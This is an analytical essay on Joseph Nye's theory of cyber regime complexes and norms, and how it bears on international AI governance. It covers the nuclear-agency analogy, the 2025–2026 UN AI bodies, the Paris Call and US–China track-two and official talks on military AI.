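# Joseph Nye on norms, regime complexes and international coordination on AI

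## Who was Joseph Nye, and what did he mean by a regime complex?

Joseph S. Nye Jr. (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard from 1964 and served in the Carter and Clinton administrations. Much of his work concerns how states cooperate when no government stands above them. His few, short statements on artificial intelligence draw on a theory of governance that he had worked out at length for cyberspace.

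In 1977, Nye and Robert Keohane published *Power and Interdependence*, which tried to account for the growing influence of multinational companies, social movements and international organisations, according to Harvard Kennedy School's obituary of Nye. The book is an early work of regime theory, the study of the rules that states build around particular problems. Nye was Deputy Under Secretary of State for Security Assistance, Science and Technology from 1977 to 1979, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Samuel Nye*. He oversaw nuclear non-proliferation during the Carter years, as the school's dean wrote in *A message from Dean Jeremy Weinstein*. He turned to cyberspace in about 2010 and later sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials, academics and civil-society experts that a Dutch think tank launched in 2017 to propose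 rules for states.

In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, Nye (2014) defined norms as "shared expectations about appropriate behaviour". These expectations may describe what states usually do, prescribe what they ought to do, or both, and they may or may not be backed by law. A regime is a set of norms, rules and procedures that governs one issue and has some internal order. A regime complex is a loosely linked set of regimes on related issues. Nye placed it midway between a single legal instrument and fragmented arrangements with no identifiable core. Keohane and David Victor had already applied the idea to climate change.

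A confidence-building measure is more modest than any of these. It is a practical step, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another. For example, the United States and Russia agreed to extend their hotline arrangements to cyber incidents, shortly before they fell out over Ukraine in 2014.

### The argument of 2014

The 2014 paper came out of a dispute at a December 2012 conference in Dubai. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, held the conference ostensibly to update the rules for telephony, but the underlying disagreement was over how far the ITU should govern the Internet. Authoritarian and many developing countries wanted it to have a larger role, while Western governments defended the existing mix of companies, engineers, non-profit bodies and states. The Western side lost the vote 89 to 55, and commentators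 began to worry about a new Cold War. Nye thought many of these fears were overstated.

To explain why, he drew a deliberately incomplete map of who already governed what. In and around a large oval, he placed the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict, the UN's groups of governmental experts, the ITU, the World Trade Organization (WTO), Interpol, the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, civil-rights organisations, official and unofficial dialogues between rival powers, and the routing decisions of Internet service providers.

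One small, orderly part of it is close to a true regime, run by ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages domain names, and the engineers' bodies that set technical standards. These organisations have little control over crime, war, spying, privacy or censorship. Many of the organisations that do affect those issues, including the WTO, have their power base outside cyberspace. Nye therefore agreed with the Internet scholar Laura DeNardis that asking whether the UN or some other organisation should control the Internet "makes no sense whatsoever".

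Nye's argument depends on the parts of a regime complex being only loosely linked. A government can therefore reject the rules on one issue and still keep to the rules on another. China and the United States can use the Internet for trade while they differ over human rights and control of content. Countries can pursue cybercriminals together while they disagree about espionage or the laws of war.

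A treaty for all of cyberspace would put these issues into one negotiation, and the parties do not agree on what that negotiation would be about. Western countries speak of "cyber security", while Russia and China speak of "information security", which includes censoring material that democratic constitutions protect. In a single treaty, that dispute could delay work on crime or technical standards, where interests are closer. Nye concluded that trying to write such a broad treaty "could be counterproductive". But he thought a narrower one for domain names and standards might make sense, and crime seemed to him ripe for agreement between states.

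Loose links also allow clubs to form, small groups of like-minded states that adopt a norm first and try to extend it later. Nye's best example is the club that the United States, Europe and Japan formed within the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. When other countries' share of trade grew, the United States supported expanding the agreement into the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose general rules allowed members to extend club deals to many more countries. Even China, which joined late, found it worthwhile to comply with WTO judgments against it.

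The same paper discusses a less successful case, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Forty-two states had ratified it by 2014, but Russia, China and many post-colonial countries objected to the norms' European origin and to obligations they saw as intrusions on their sovereignty. A club's agreement can therefore spread to other states, or it can put them off because they had no part in writing it. Nye gave no rule for predicting which will happen.

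### Four measures

Since the issues differ so much, Nye compared them on four measures. Depth is how coherent the rules are, meaning whether they form an ordered set and support one another. Breadth is the number of states and other actors that have accepted them. Fabric is the mix of actors. It is tight where governments hold control and loose where companies, engineers or criminals matter more. Compliance is how widely actors behave as the norms require. Four of the seven rows in his table are shown below.

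| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | Loose | High |
| Crime | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Medium | Low | Tight | Low |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |

Domain names score well because everyone who wants to be online has an interest in a single working system of addresses. Governments argued about ICANN's American ties, but no state had found that it would gain by no longer complying. The fabric is loose, but this isn't a defect. Engineers run the standards bodies by what they call "rough consensus and running code", and votes by states play little part.

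Espionage is the opposite case. International law does not forbid it, though it often breaks the domestic law of the target country. During the Cold War the two sides limited friction by expelling each other's spies in rough proportion. Nothing similar had developed online, where spying is easy and relatively safe. The United States tried to establish a norm that would separate theft of commercial secrets from ordinary spying, but Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 overshadowed the effort. Interests this far apart provide little basis for a regime, and Nye expects cyberspace to remain a regime complex for some time because of the gap between the two rows.

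The individual ratings are rough, and some differ between the table and the text. Nye rated compliance on war and sabotage "low" in the table but "mixed" in the text, where he weighed the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges and the network attacks that accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia against press reports that the United States had held back from cyberattacks in Iraq and Libya for fear of harming civilians. He rated the fabric of espionage "mixed" in the table and "loose" in the text. He gave privacy medium depth in the table but wrote in the text that its norms lack depth. Nye published no scoring rule, so the table is best read as a summary of his judgement. The contrast between domain names and espionage holds despite these inconsistencies.

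### The grid of 2017

Three years later, in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, Nye (2017) rearranged the same material. He cited a definition from *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016), in which a norm is a collective expectation of proper behaviour and is not legally binding. He then set aside the distinction between laws and norms to consider everything that might restrain a state. He sorted these restraints by how formal they are and how many parties they cover.

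| | Agreements | State practice | Norms and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ICANN | Routing practices and exchanges | UN expert group |
| Several parties | Budapest convention on cybercrime | Like-minded groups | G20, regional organisations |
| Two parties | US–China deal on commercial cyber-espionage | Mutual dependence and self-restraint | Confidence-building measures, US–Russia hotline |

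ICANN, a non-profit corporation under American law, occupies the cell where one would expect to find a worldwide treaty. Nye advised working in many cells at once and letting progress in one support progress in another. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to use cyber-espionage for commercial advantage. The G20 then adopted the same norm, and China agreed to it in talks with several other states.

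The advice also addresses a problem in the UN process. The expert group grew from 15 members to 25, and about 70 countries had expressed interest in joining. A small group can agree more easily, but its norms carry less authority among the UN's 193 members. Nye suggested that "many homes may be better than one" and that too much of the burden should not fall on a single institution.

In the paper, Nye also preferred a taboo on attacking certain targets to a ban on possessing cyber weapons. Whether a program is a weapon depends on what its user intends, so nobody could reliably enforce such a ban. The United States had proposed a pledge not to use cyber tools against civilian facilities in peacetime, and the UN experts took this approach in 2015. Nye wanted confidence-building measures to support the taboo, such as promises to help with forensic investigations and to leave computer emergency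 teams alone.

### How the cyber norms have fared

The experts' 2015 report contained 11 voluntary norms, which the UN General Assembly endorsed that December. They include not attacking civilian infrastructure, not letting others use a state's territory for wrongful acts, and helping other states when asked. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) claimed that norms for cyberspace were developing in the usual way, "slowly but steadily, over the course of decades".

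He gave four reasons why a state would let a norm restrain it. The most straightforward is coordination. States mostly leave the domain name system alone because without it there is no Internet. The second is prudence, and his example was privateers, the private ships that navies hired in the eighteenth century and gave up in the nineteenth, when their pillaging became too costly. A government may also fear for its reputation, as with biological weapons, which a state must now develop in secret. Finally, pressure can come from within the country, from voters or businesses such as cyber-insurers that want common standards.

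Since 2015, states have followed the norms poorly where the stakes are highest. In the same month that the General Assembly endorsed the norms, Russia, which had helped write them, attacked Ukraine's power grid and left roughly 225,000 people without electricity for several hours. China kept its pledge on commercial espionage for only a year or so, according to private security companies. Nye noted that the relapse came as economic relations worsened and tariff wars began. If the trade dispute caused the relapse, the episode counts against his theory, because the loose links in a regime complex were supposed to stop a quarrel over trade from spreading to an agreement on spying.

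Later reports are also critical. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, a review for the Swiss-based organisation ICT4Peace, judged that states have frequently honoured the norms "in the breach", and cited the evidently widespread planting of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, reported that agencies in ten countries had warned in April that state espionage against critical infrastructure was becoming more frequent and sophisticated. Compliance appears to be best in the Internet's shared technical infrastructure, as Nye's table would lead one to expect.

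The institutions have made more progress than states' behaviour has. In July 2025, a UN working group open to all member states finished with a report that every participant accepted. As Meyer recounts, the report added nothing to the 11 norms, but it created the first permanent UN forum on the subject, called the Global Mechanism, with a review conference provisionally set for 2031. In May 2024, the working group had already set up a directory that lets officials in different countries contact one another directly during a cyber incident, a confidence-building measure of the kind Nye favoured.

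The new forum held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7–11 December. The old disputes continued. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Several outside organisations' requests to take part met objections, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital-rights organisation, warned that a consensus rule could slow the forum down if it comes to mean unanimity. Only 37 states have so far published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse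 voices* (2026).

The 2014 paper has held up as a forecast. There is still no single regime, and Russia's campaign for a general treaty has not produced one. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, a 2024 survey of the field in the academic journal *Contemporary Security Policy*, describes a regime complex made up almost entirely of informal bodies. Its explanation is less favorable to the arrangement than Nye's. On its account, the United States did not want binding rules to limit its freedom of action, Russia and China wanted a treaty largely to impose such limits, and the great powers ended up with loose norms because they could not agree on anything firmer. This does not show that a treaty would have worked worse.

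Critics have a blunter complaint: states sign up to norms and then break them, and nothing happens. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences aside, few institutions escape the charge of

 — 

[Correction: please delete the unfinished sentence just above, beginning "The American Academy of Arts and Sciences aside". It was a drafting error and nothing in the sources supports it. The section continues here.]

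The Internet Governance Project (2018) criticised a Washington consensus on cyber norms and named Nye's papers as part of it. The think tank Interface similarly argues in *Cyber Red Flags* that the UN norms often lack the clarity, practical guidance and enforcement needed to prevent irresponsible conduct. Meyer doubts that declarations will improve behaviour without some form of review, and ICT4Peace has proposed that states examine one another's conduct, as they already do in the UN Human Rights Council.

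Nye replied that violations can weaken a norm without making it irrelevant. Other states can still hold the violator to the norm, and the victim can use it to justify a response and recruit allies. In his foreword to Klimburg's *New Conditions and Constellations in Cyber* (2021), Nye called norms necessary but insufficient, and in the 2022 essay he paired them with stronger defences, targeted retaliation and regular consultation between rivals.

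The reply is reasonable, but it depends on somebody invoking the norm after a breach. Nye observed in 2017 that the attack on Ukraine's grid was "not flagged and debated" as a possible violation of the UN report. He also conceded that norms can go backwards when relations between states turn bitter, and that nobody can measure how long a norm should take to mature. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell a slow-growing norm from one that has failed.

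## Did Nye want a single international agency for AI?

Nuclear energy has an international agency whose inspectors check whether states are keeping their promises, but cyberspace does not. Since 2023, company founders and officials have proposed a similar agency for AI. Nye worked on both nuclear and cyber policy, but he never clearly chose between the two models for AI. His writing on cyberspace points towards several linked bodies, though in 2018 he reportedly suggested that international institutions should monitor national AI programmes.

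### The nuclear model

Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology, as Afina and Lewis note in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023). A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and the agency's inspectors visit to confirm that none of it has gone into weapons. If the figures don't match, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, but the agency has no force of its own.

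States accept these inspections mostly because of a separate agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, five nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their civilian programmes to the IAEA, and in return they gain access to civilian technology.

Nye's work for Carter dealt with a gap in this arrangement. A country could keep to the treaty and still stockpile plutonium, which works in both reactors and bombs. In *The American Century*, a talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2024, Nye recalled that people in the 1970s generally believed uranium would run out and plutonium would have to replace it. The alternative was a "once through" fuel cycle, which leaves the plutonium locked up in spent fuel. In a 2024 Project Syndicate interview, *Joseph S. Nye, Jr.*,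 he called this a major reason why only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Despite their Cold War divisions, the leading exporters of nuclear technology also agreed in 1978 to hold back the most sensitive plants and know-how.

The nuclear system therefore consists of a treaty, an inspectorate and an understanding among exporters, which governments put together over about twenty years. The best-known proposal for AI is modeled mainly on the inspectorate. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", meaning efforts to build AI that surpasses human intelligence. Their agency would inspect and audit projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers released the results. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea. Afina and Lewis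 objected that the two technologies are very different and that the nuclear model would work very poorly for AI.

### What Nye said about AI institutions

Nye made his earliest known remarks on the subject at a conference at Harvard on 20 September 2018. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which organised the conference, summarised them in *Professor Joseph Nye addressed the problem of norms for AI*. According to this short summary, Nye wanted a treaty to control AI in warfare and suggested international institutions that would "essentially monitor the various programs in AI in various countries".

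This is the closest he came to endorsing an IAEA for AI, but two sentences of paraphrase are weak evidence. The summary does not specify whether the monitors could enter a laboratory or would only publish reviews of what governments disclosed. It also uses the plural "institutions".

In October 2023, about five months after the OpenAI proposal, Nye gave a speech in Beijing and did not take up the idea. In the transcript, *Joseph Nye says China, U.S. need to "power with"* (Wang, Jia and Yang, 2023), he described nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success and military AI as a new problem that would require cooperation. He also said that the effect of norms depends on the distribution of power, and that rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union had paralysed the UN in many of its functions. The point applies to an AI agency too, though he wasn't discussing one. Its inspectors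 would need access to American and Chinese laboratories, which both governments would have to grant.

Nye returned to the nuclear precedents in an August 2024 Arab News column, *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*. He cited the NPT, which by then had 191 members, the IAEA's inspections and the 1978 export restraint. He wrote that "such a precedent suggests some paths for AI" despite "obvious differences" between the technologies, but he did not specify the paths or the differences.

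The sentence directly follows the one about 1978, so "such a precedent" may refer only to the exporters' agreement. If so, Nye was thinking more about controlling the supply of key equipment than about inspectors. The same column mentions American export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips and to the Dutch machines that make them. Unlike the 1978 agreement, in which rival exporters jointly held back from selling to third countries, these controls are a measure by one rival against the other.

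Nye is not known to have called for a regime complex for AI or rejected an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. In his February 2024 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he mentioned AI only as a source of convincing fake pictures before elections. AI does not come up in the Project Syndicate interview about his memoir or in an interview on relations with China for the website China-US Focus.

The view that Nye would have preferred several bodies for AI is an inference from his work on cyberspace, where he opposed putting many separate disputes into one broad treaty. AI also combines military, commercial and political disputes, and private companies control much of the technology. In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye wrote that the record of norms in other fields should dispel the notion that "this issue and this time are different". He was writing about cyberspace, but by the same reasoning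 he would probably have looked to earlier cases for AI too.

The 2018 remarks partly contradict this inference. They conflict with it less if the agency has a narrow task, because Nye did not object to a single orderly regime where interests converge, as they do on domain names. An agency that only monitored the largest AI projects could be one part of a regime complex, but one responsible for everything from censorship to autonomous weapons would go against most of what he wrote about cyberspace.

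### The case for several bodies

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick applied the regime complex argument to AI, which Nye did not do. They wrote that the search for a single institution had faded less than a year after OpenAI's proposal. They list four tasks for international governance: building a shared scientific understanding of AI, setting standards, spreading the benefits to poorer countries, and protecting states against dangerous uses.

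Some of these tasks need a body open to every state, while others may be feasible only among a few countries that have the relevant technology or share the same aims. Companies can take formal seats in some bodies but not others. States can also start with non-binding declarations, before anyone has ratified a treaty, and build them into existing organisations later. All of this is close to Nye's 2014 reasoning about cyberspace.

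Klein and Patrick are less positive about how cyberspace turned out, calling it a "cautionary tale" of how discord among major powers can produce extreme fragmentation. When no institution is in charge, several bodies may duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and it becomes harder to hold governments accountable. A dissatisfied state can turn to a friendlier forum or found a rival one. Klein and Patrick recommend shared principles from the outset and wide participation on some issues, and they approved of Britain's decision to invite China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

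Nye considered the arrangement workable, while they see it as a warning. The views differ partly because cyberspace includes both domain names, which rivals share an interest in coordinating, and espionage, which rivals have little shared interest in restraining. Military uses of AI look more like espionage in this respect.

The dispute over one agency or many continues. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call for stronger controls on the most advanced AI. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and reports of incidents. They also propose exploring a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

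Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but has doubts about the institution. He would model AI governance on the Internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate number resources, and common protocols connect the system. The Internet is also Nye's best example, but it works because states would lose by damaging the system. A company that skips a safety test loses nothing comparable and may gain time on its competitors.

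Komaitis's argument about expertise is more persuasive. Too few institutions can test advanced models independently, so governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need. A new global agency would start with the same shortage. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, gives a more limited warning that the UN should be cautious about creating an overly broad AI agency without a specific mandate. This does not rule out an agency that has one.

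### When breaking the rules pays

A harder problem for Nye's approach is that a norm may fail when the gain from breaking it is large. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governance below the level of the state is insufficient when people gain more from harmful actions than they lose through others' disapproval, and they expect this to be the case with AI. The argument extends fairly easily to governments, as Russia's 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid suggests.

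Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This finding weakens the case for a strict agency at least as much as the case for norms, because the major powers would have to accept the agency's limits.

They see a strong precedent for only one multilateral option, "non-proliferation plus norms of use", or NPT+. States would limit the spread of the most advanced AI and agree on how those that have it may use it. The proposal also includes ways to share the benefits, according to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. A small group of advanced states would still hold a privileged position, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty as well.

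Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons, so they consider two alternatives. One is a set of verified limits on developing and using AI, but verification may face problems that have no technical solution. The other is an international monopoly, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, but states might have to give up some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

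NPT+ is closer to Nye's known views than an inspectorate alone. It combines restraint in supplying a technology, which he cited with approval in 2024, with norms about use, which he preferred in cyberspace. He might still have doubted the non-proliferation half. He rejected a ban on possessing cyber weapons because code can be harmless or dangerous depending on its user, and the same is true of AI. But advanced models also need large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can control more easily than code.

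### What the nuclear comparison can show

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and it changes faster than an international institution can respond. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear technology from the start. No agreement about AI's risks exists like the one about nuclear risks that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

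Some researchers in the review think verification is manageable. Baker argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before, if they concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on computing hardware, but they point out that chips emit no radiation for a detector to find. Once someone releases a trained model, others can also copy it, which is not possible with nuclear material.

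The political history may matter more than the technical differences. In 1946 the United States presented the UN with the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, think the Soviets did so because they believed the plan would cement American dominance. In their view, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring the bomb. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share some idea of what a stable situation would look like.

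Similarly, Nye told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that coming so close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis had probably helped to start arms control.

Hatz mainly concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any particular institution. The review includes only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so it leaves out most people who think the comparison is a waste of time. Negotiators can learn from nuclear history what to expect, such as resentment of unequal obligations, but a single case can't show that an AI agency would succeed.

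Nuclear lessons about norms may be easier to apply to AI than the nuclear inspectorate model. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, suggests that the process that built the nuclear taboos could also stigmatise unethical uses of AI. It recommends that great powers begin with reciprocal steps to reduce risk, which is close to what Nye advised for cyberspace.

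### The bodies that exist in late 2026

No international agency inspects AI laboratories. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies with lighter tasks, as announced in the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to UN India, its 40 members come from different regions and disciplines. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the panel warned in June 2026 that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice and which first met in July 2026.

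Other initiatives have started outside these two bodies. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025). In September 2026, President Trump brought together company executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times's *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

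This looks like an early and uneven regime complex. Of Klein and Patrick's four tasks, scientific understanding has a dedicated body. On access, participants at a November 2026 summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Protection against dangerous uses has the least institutional support, and Guterres has concentrated on this gap. In September he said that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

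At the end of the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He had backed an agency like the IAEA in 2023, but his new call leaves open whether one body or several would provide the oversight. The deadline is ambitious compared with the UN's work on cyberspace, where a decade passed between its 2015 norms and its decision to create a permanent forum.

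Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a smaller group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

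The table below rates the Paris Call on Nye's four measures. The ratings are illustrative and are not Nye's own, since he died eighteen months before the Call was signed.

| Measure | Illustrative rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Low | Two general promises, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
| Breadth | Low among states, medium among developers | Six countries, but several leading companies |
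| Fabric | Mixed | Governments and companies signed together |
| Compliance | Unknown | Less than a month old, and "where appropriate" makes a breach hard to identify |

The Paris Call is a club in Nye's sense, but its signatories have much less to offer newcomers than the 1947 trade club he describes, which could offer access to large markets. The Paris signatories can offer mainly access to the alerts.

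## What did Nye hope for from talks between the United States and China?

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, stayed out of the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Nye wanted their presidents to discuss the military uses of AI and well-connected citizens to explore the subject unofficially. In 2018 he had reportedly wanted a treaty on AI in warfare. By 2024 he was relaying a more modest aim, a shared understanding of what it means to keep humans in control.

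### Why talk unofficially?

Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between citizens of two countries, typically former officials, retired officers and academics, who are in touch with their governments but speak only for themselves. Nye (2024) wrote in *US-China cooperation remains possible* that such talks can be more candid because they are "unofficial and disavowable". A government can adopt an idea from the talks or deny any connection with it, but if a minister suggests the same thing, the other side will treat it as an offer.

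Nye's historical example was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. In Project Syndicate's *Joseph S. Nye, Jr., Says More*, he said the conferences helped lead to nuclear arms control, and that non-governmental groups can sometimes explore and convey information better than government meetings "bound by protocol". He didn't name an agreement that Pugwash influenced, and such influence is hard to prove because the deniability that lets people speak freely also hides where an idea came from.

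### The Beijing meeting of 2024

In spring 2024 Nye chaired a track-two dialogue in Beijing. The American delegation came from the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan forum on security policy that he had co-founded in 1984. The Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, assembled the Chinese group. It was the two groups' sixth meeting in about a decade and took place around the time Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, visited.

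On the most contentious issues, the participants mostly repeated their governments' positions. A retired Chinese general warned that "Taiwan is the core of our core issues." Nye found the discussion more interesting once it turned to cooperation. The group compared the relationship to a soccer match, in which the teams compete fiercely but kick the ball instead of each other and stay inside the lines. It identified seven areas for possible cooperation: climate change, public health, nuclear weapons, AI, trade, Chinese industrial overcapacity, and contacts between ordinary people such as students and journalists.

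The group agreed that AI called for private talks behind closed doors as well as government talks, particularly about military uses. Nye reported that a retired Chinese general thought arms control was unlikely but saw a big opportunity to work towards a mutual understanding of concepts, doctrine and human control. Doctrine here means an armed force's guidance on how and when to use its weapons. Two armies could promise human control and mean different things by it. One might require a person to approve every strike, while the other might only require a person to supervise a system that picks its own targets.

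The general's view resembles what the Chinese participants said about nuclear weapons. They objected to limits on their arsenal until it matched those of the United States and Russia, but they were willing to discuss nuclear doctrine and strategic stability. His remark may therefore reflect a wider Chinese preference to discuss weapons but not accept limits on them while China is behind.

Some Chinese participants also distrusted the American emphasis on "guard rails". They compared it to putting seat belts in a car that encouraged speeding. If hotlines and rules make a confrontation seem less dangerous, the United States might press China harder. Nye answered that most of the group agreed that the main objective was to avoid a crash. This doesn't fully address the worry, since drivers who feel protected may crash more often. The better reply is that the two countries were already competing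 hard without many guard rails.

### What unofficial talks can achieve

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of the American participants, David Edelman and Ryan Hass, who both used to work in government, discussed it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said the dialogue depends on mutual interest, not mutual trust. Both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and about drifting into a war neither intended.

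Officials rarely have time for what Edelman called "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, but outsiders can use them to work through a problem before governments have settled their positions. Hass described progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive.

This supports Nye's view that unofficial groups can explore ideas, but not his larger claim that they help make arms control possible. Edelman and Hass were describing their own project, and neither named a government decision that resulted from it. Edelman claimed only that track two can contribute better ideas, not that it has better access than official talks.

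Xiao Qian, their counterpart at Tsinghua, described a limit on candour that Nye did not mention. She wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that researchers need to be able to meet without fearing trouble with later travel or harm to their employers. The deniability that protects governments doesn't necessarily protect researchers from these risks.

Xiao also pointed out that companies, universities and specialist groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments make policy and manage crises. The Pugwash scientists understood the weapons they were discussing. But Nye's account of the Beijing meeting mentions retired generals and no AI developers, so it is unclear how much technical knowledge the group had.

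Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, raised a more basic objection in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He called track-two talks valuable but wrote that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". Only a government can change its orders to its armed forces or answer a hotline with authority. Xiao made the related point that experts already discuss many of the technical issues in track-two meetings and that the main obstacles are political. Nye would probably have agreed with both, because he had asked for presidential talks six months before the Beijing meeting.

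### The case for official talks

Nye made that request in his speech in Beijing on 23 October 2023. According to the transcript by Wang and colleagues, he said Xi and Biden should be discussing military AI. The two presidents were due to meet at an Asia-Pacific summit the following month, and he wanted AI on the agenda alongside economic issues.

His reason was that the two countries had to compete and cooperate at the same time, though he admitted that countries find it very hard to hold "two contradictory thoughts" at once. He expected great-power rivalry to continue, but neither country could deal with a pandemic or climate change by exerting power over the other, so they would need "power with" each other. He said that American and Chinese scientists shared information about SARS in the early 2000s and helped stop it quickly, whereas the two countries competed over COVID-19 and, in his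 view, both failed.

Military AI fits this argument less well than a pandemic does, because better military AI might give one country an advantage, while a virus gives neither one. The two countries' shared interest is narrower and lies mainly in avoiding accidents and misread signals and in keeping dangerous systems away from third parties. This is a reason to expect more from talks about human control than from talks about limiting what the systems can do.

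Nye expected that if the United States and China cooperated on AI, they would do so as rivals. In May 2024 he predicted that the age of engagement would not return, whoever won that year's American election, according to Caixin's *Dialogue Between Hu Shuli and Joseph Nye on China-U.S. Relations* (2024).

### What the two governments did

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024, according to a timeline by Fudan University. There is no evidence that Nye influenced the agreement, which came weeks after his speech.

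The Geneva meeting went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame mismatched delegations. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides expected different agendas. Sullivan, whose administration organised the American side, conceded that the meeting produced no significant results but thought it had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

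In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The retired general had thought this kind of understanding possible, but it did not originate at Nye's meeting. Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so the work had begun before the group met in Beijing. China was sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the statement was not a formal agreement. Each country had its own reasons for the restraint, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's.

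Nye died in May 2025, during a long gap in official talks on AI between the United States and China. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the gap had lasted more than two years.

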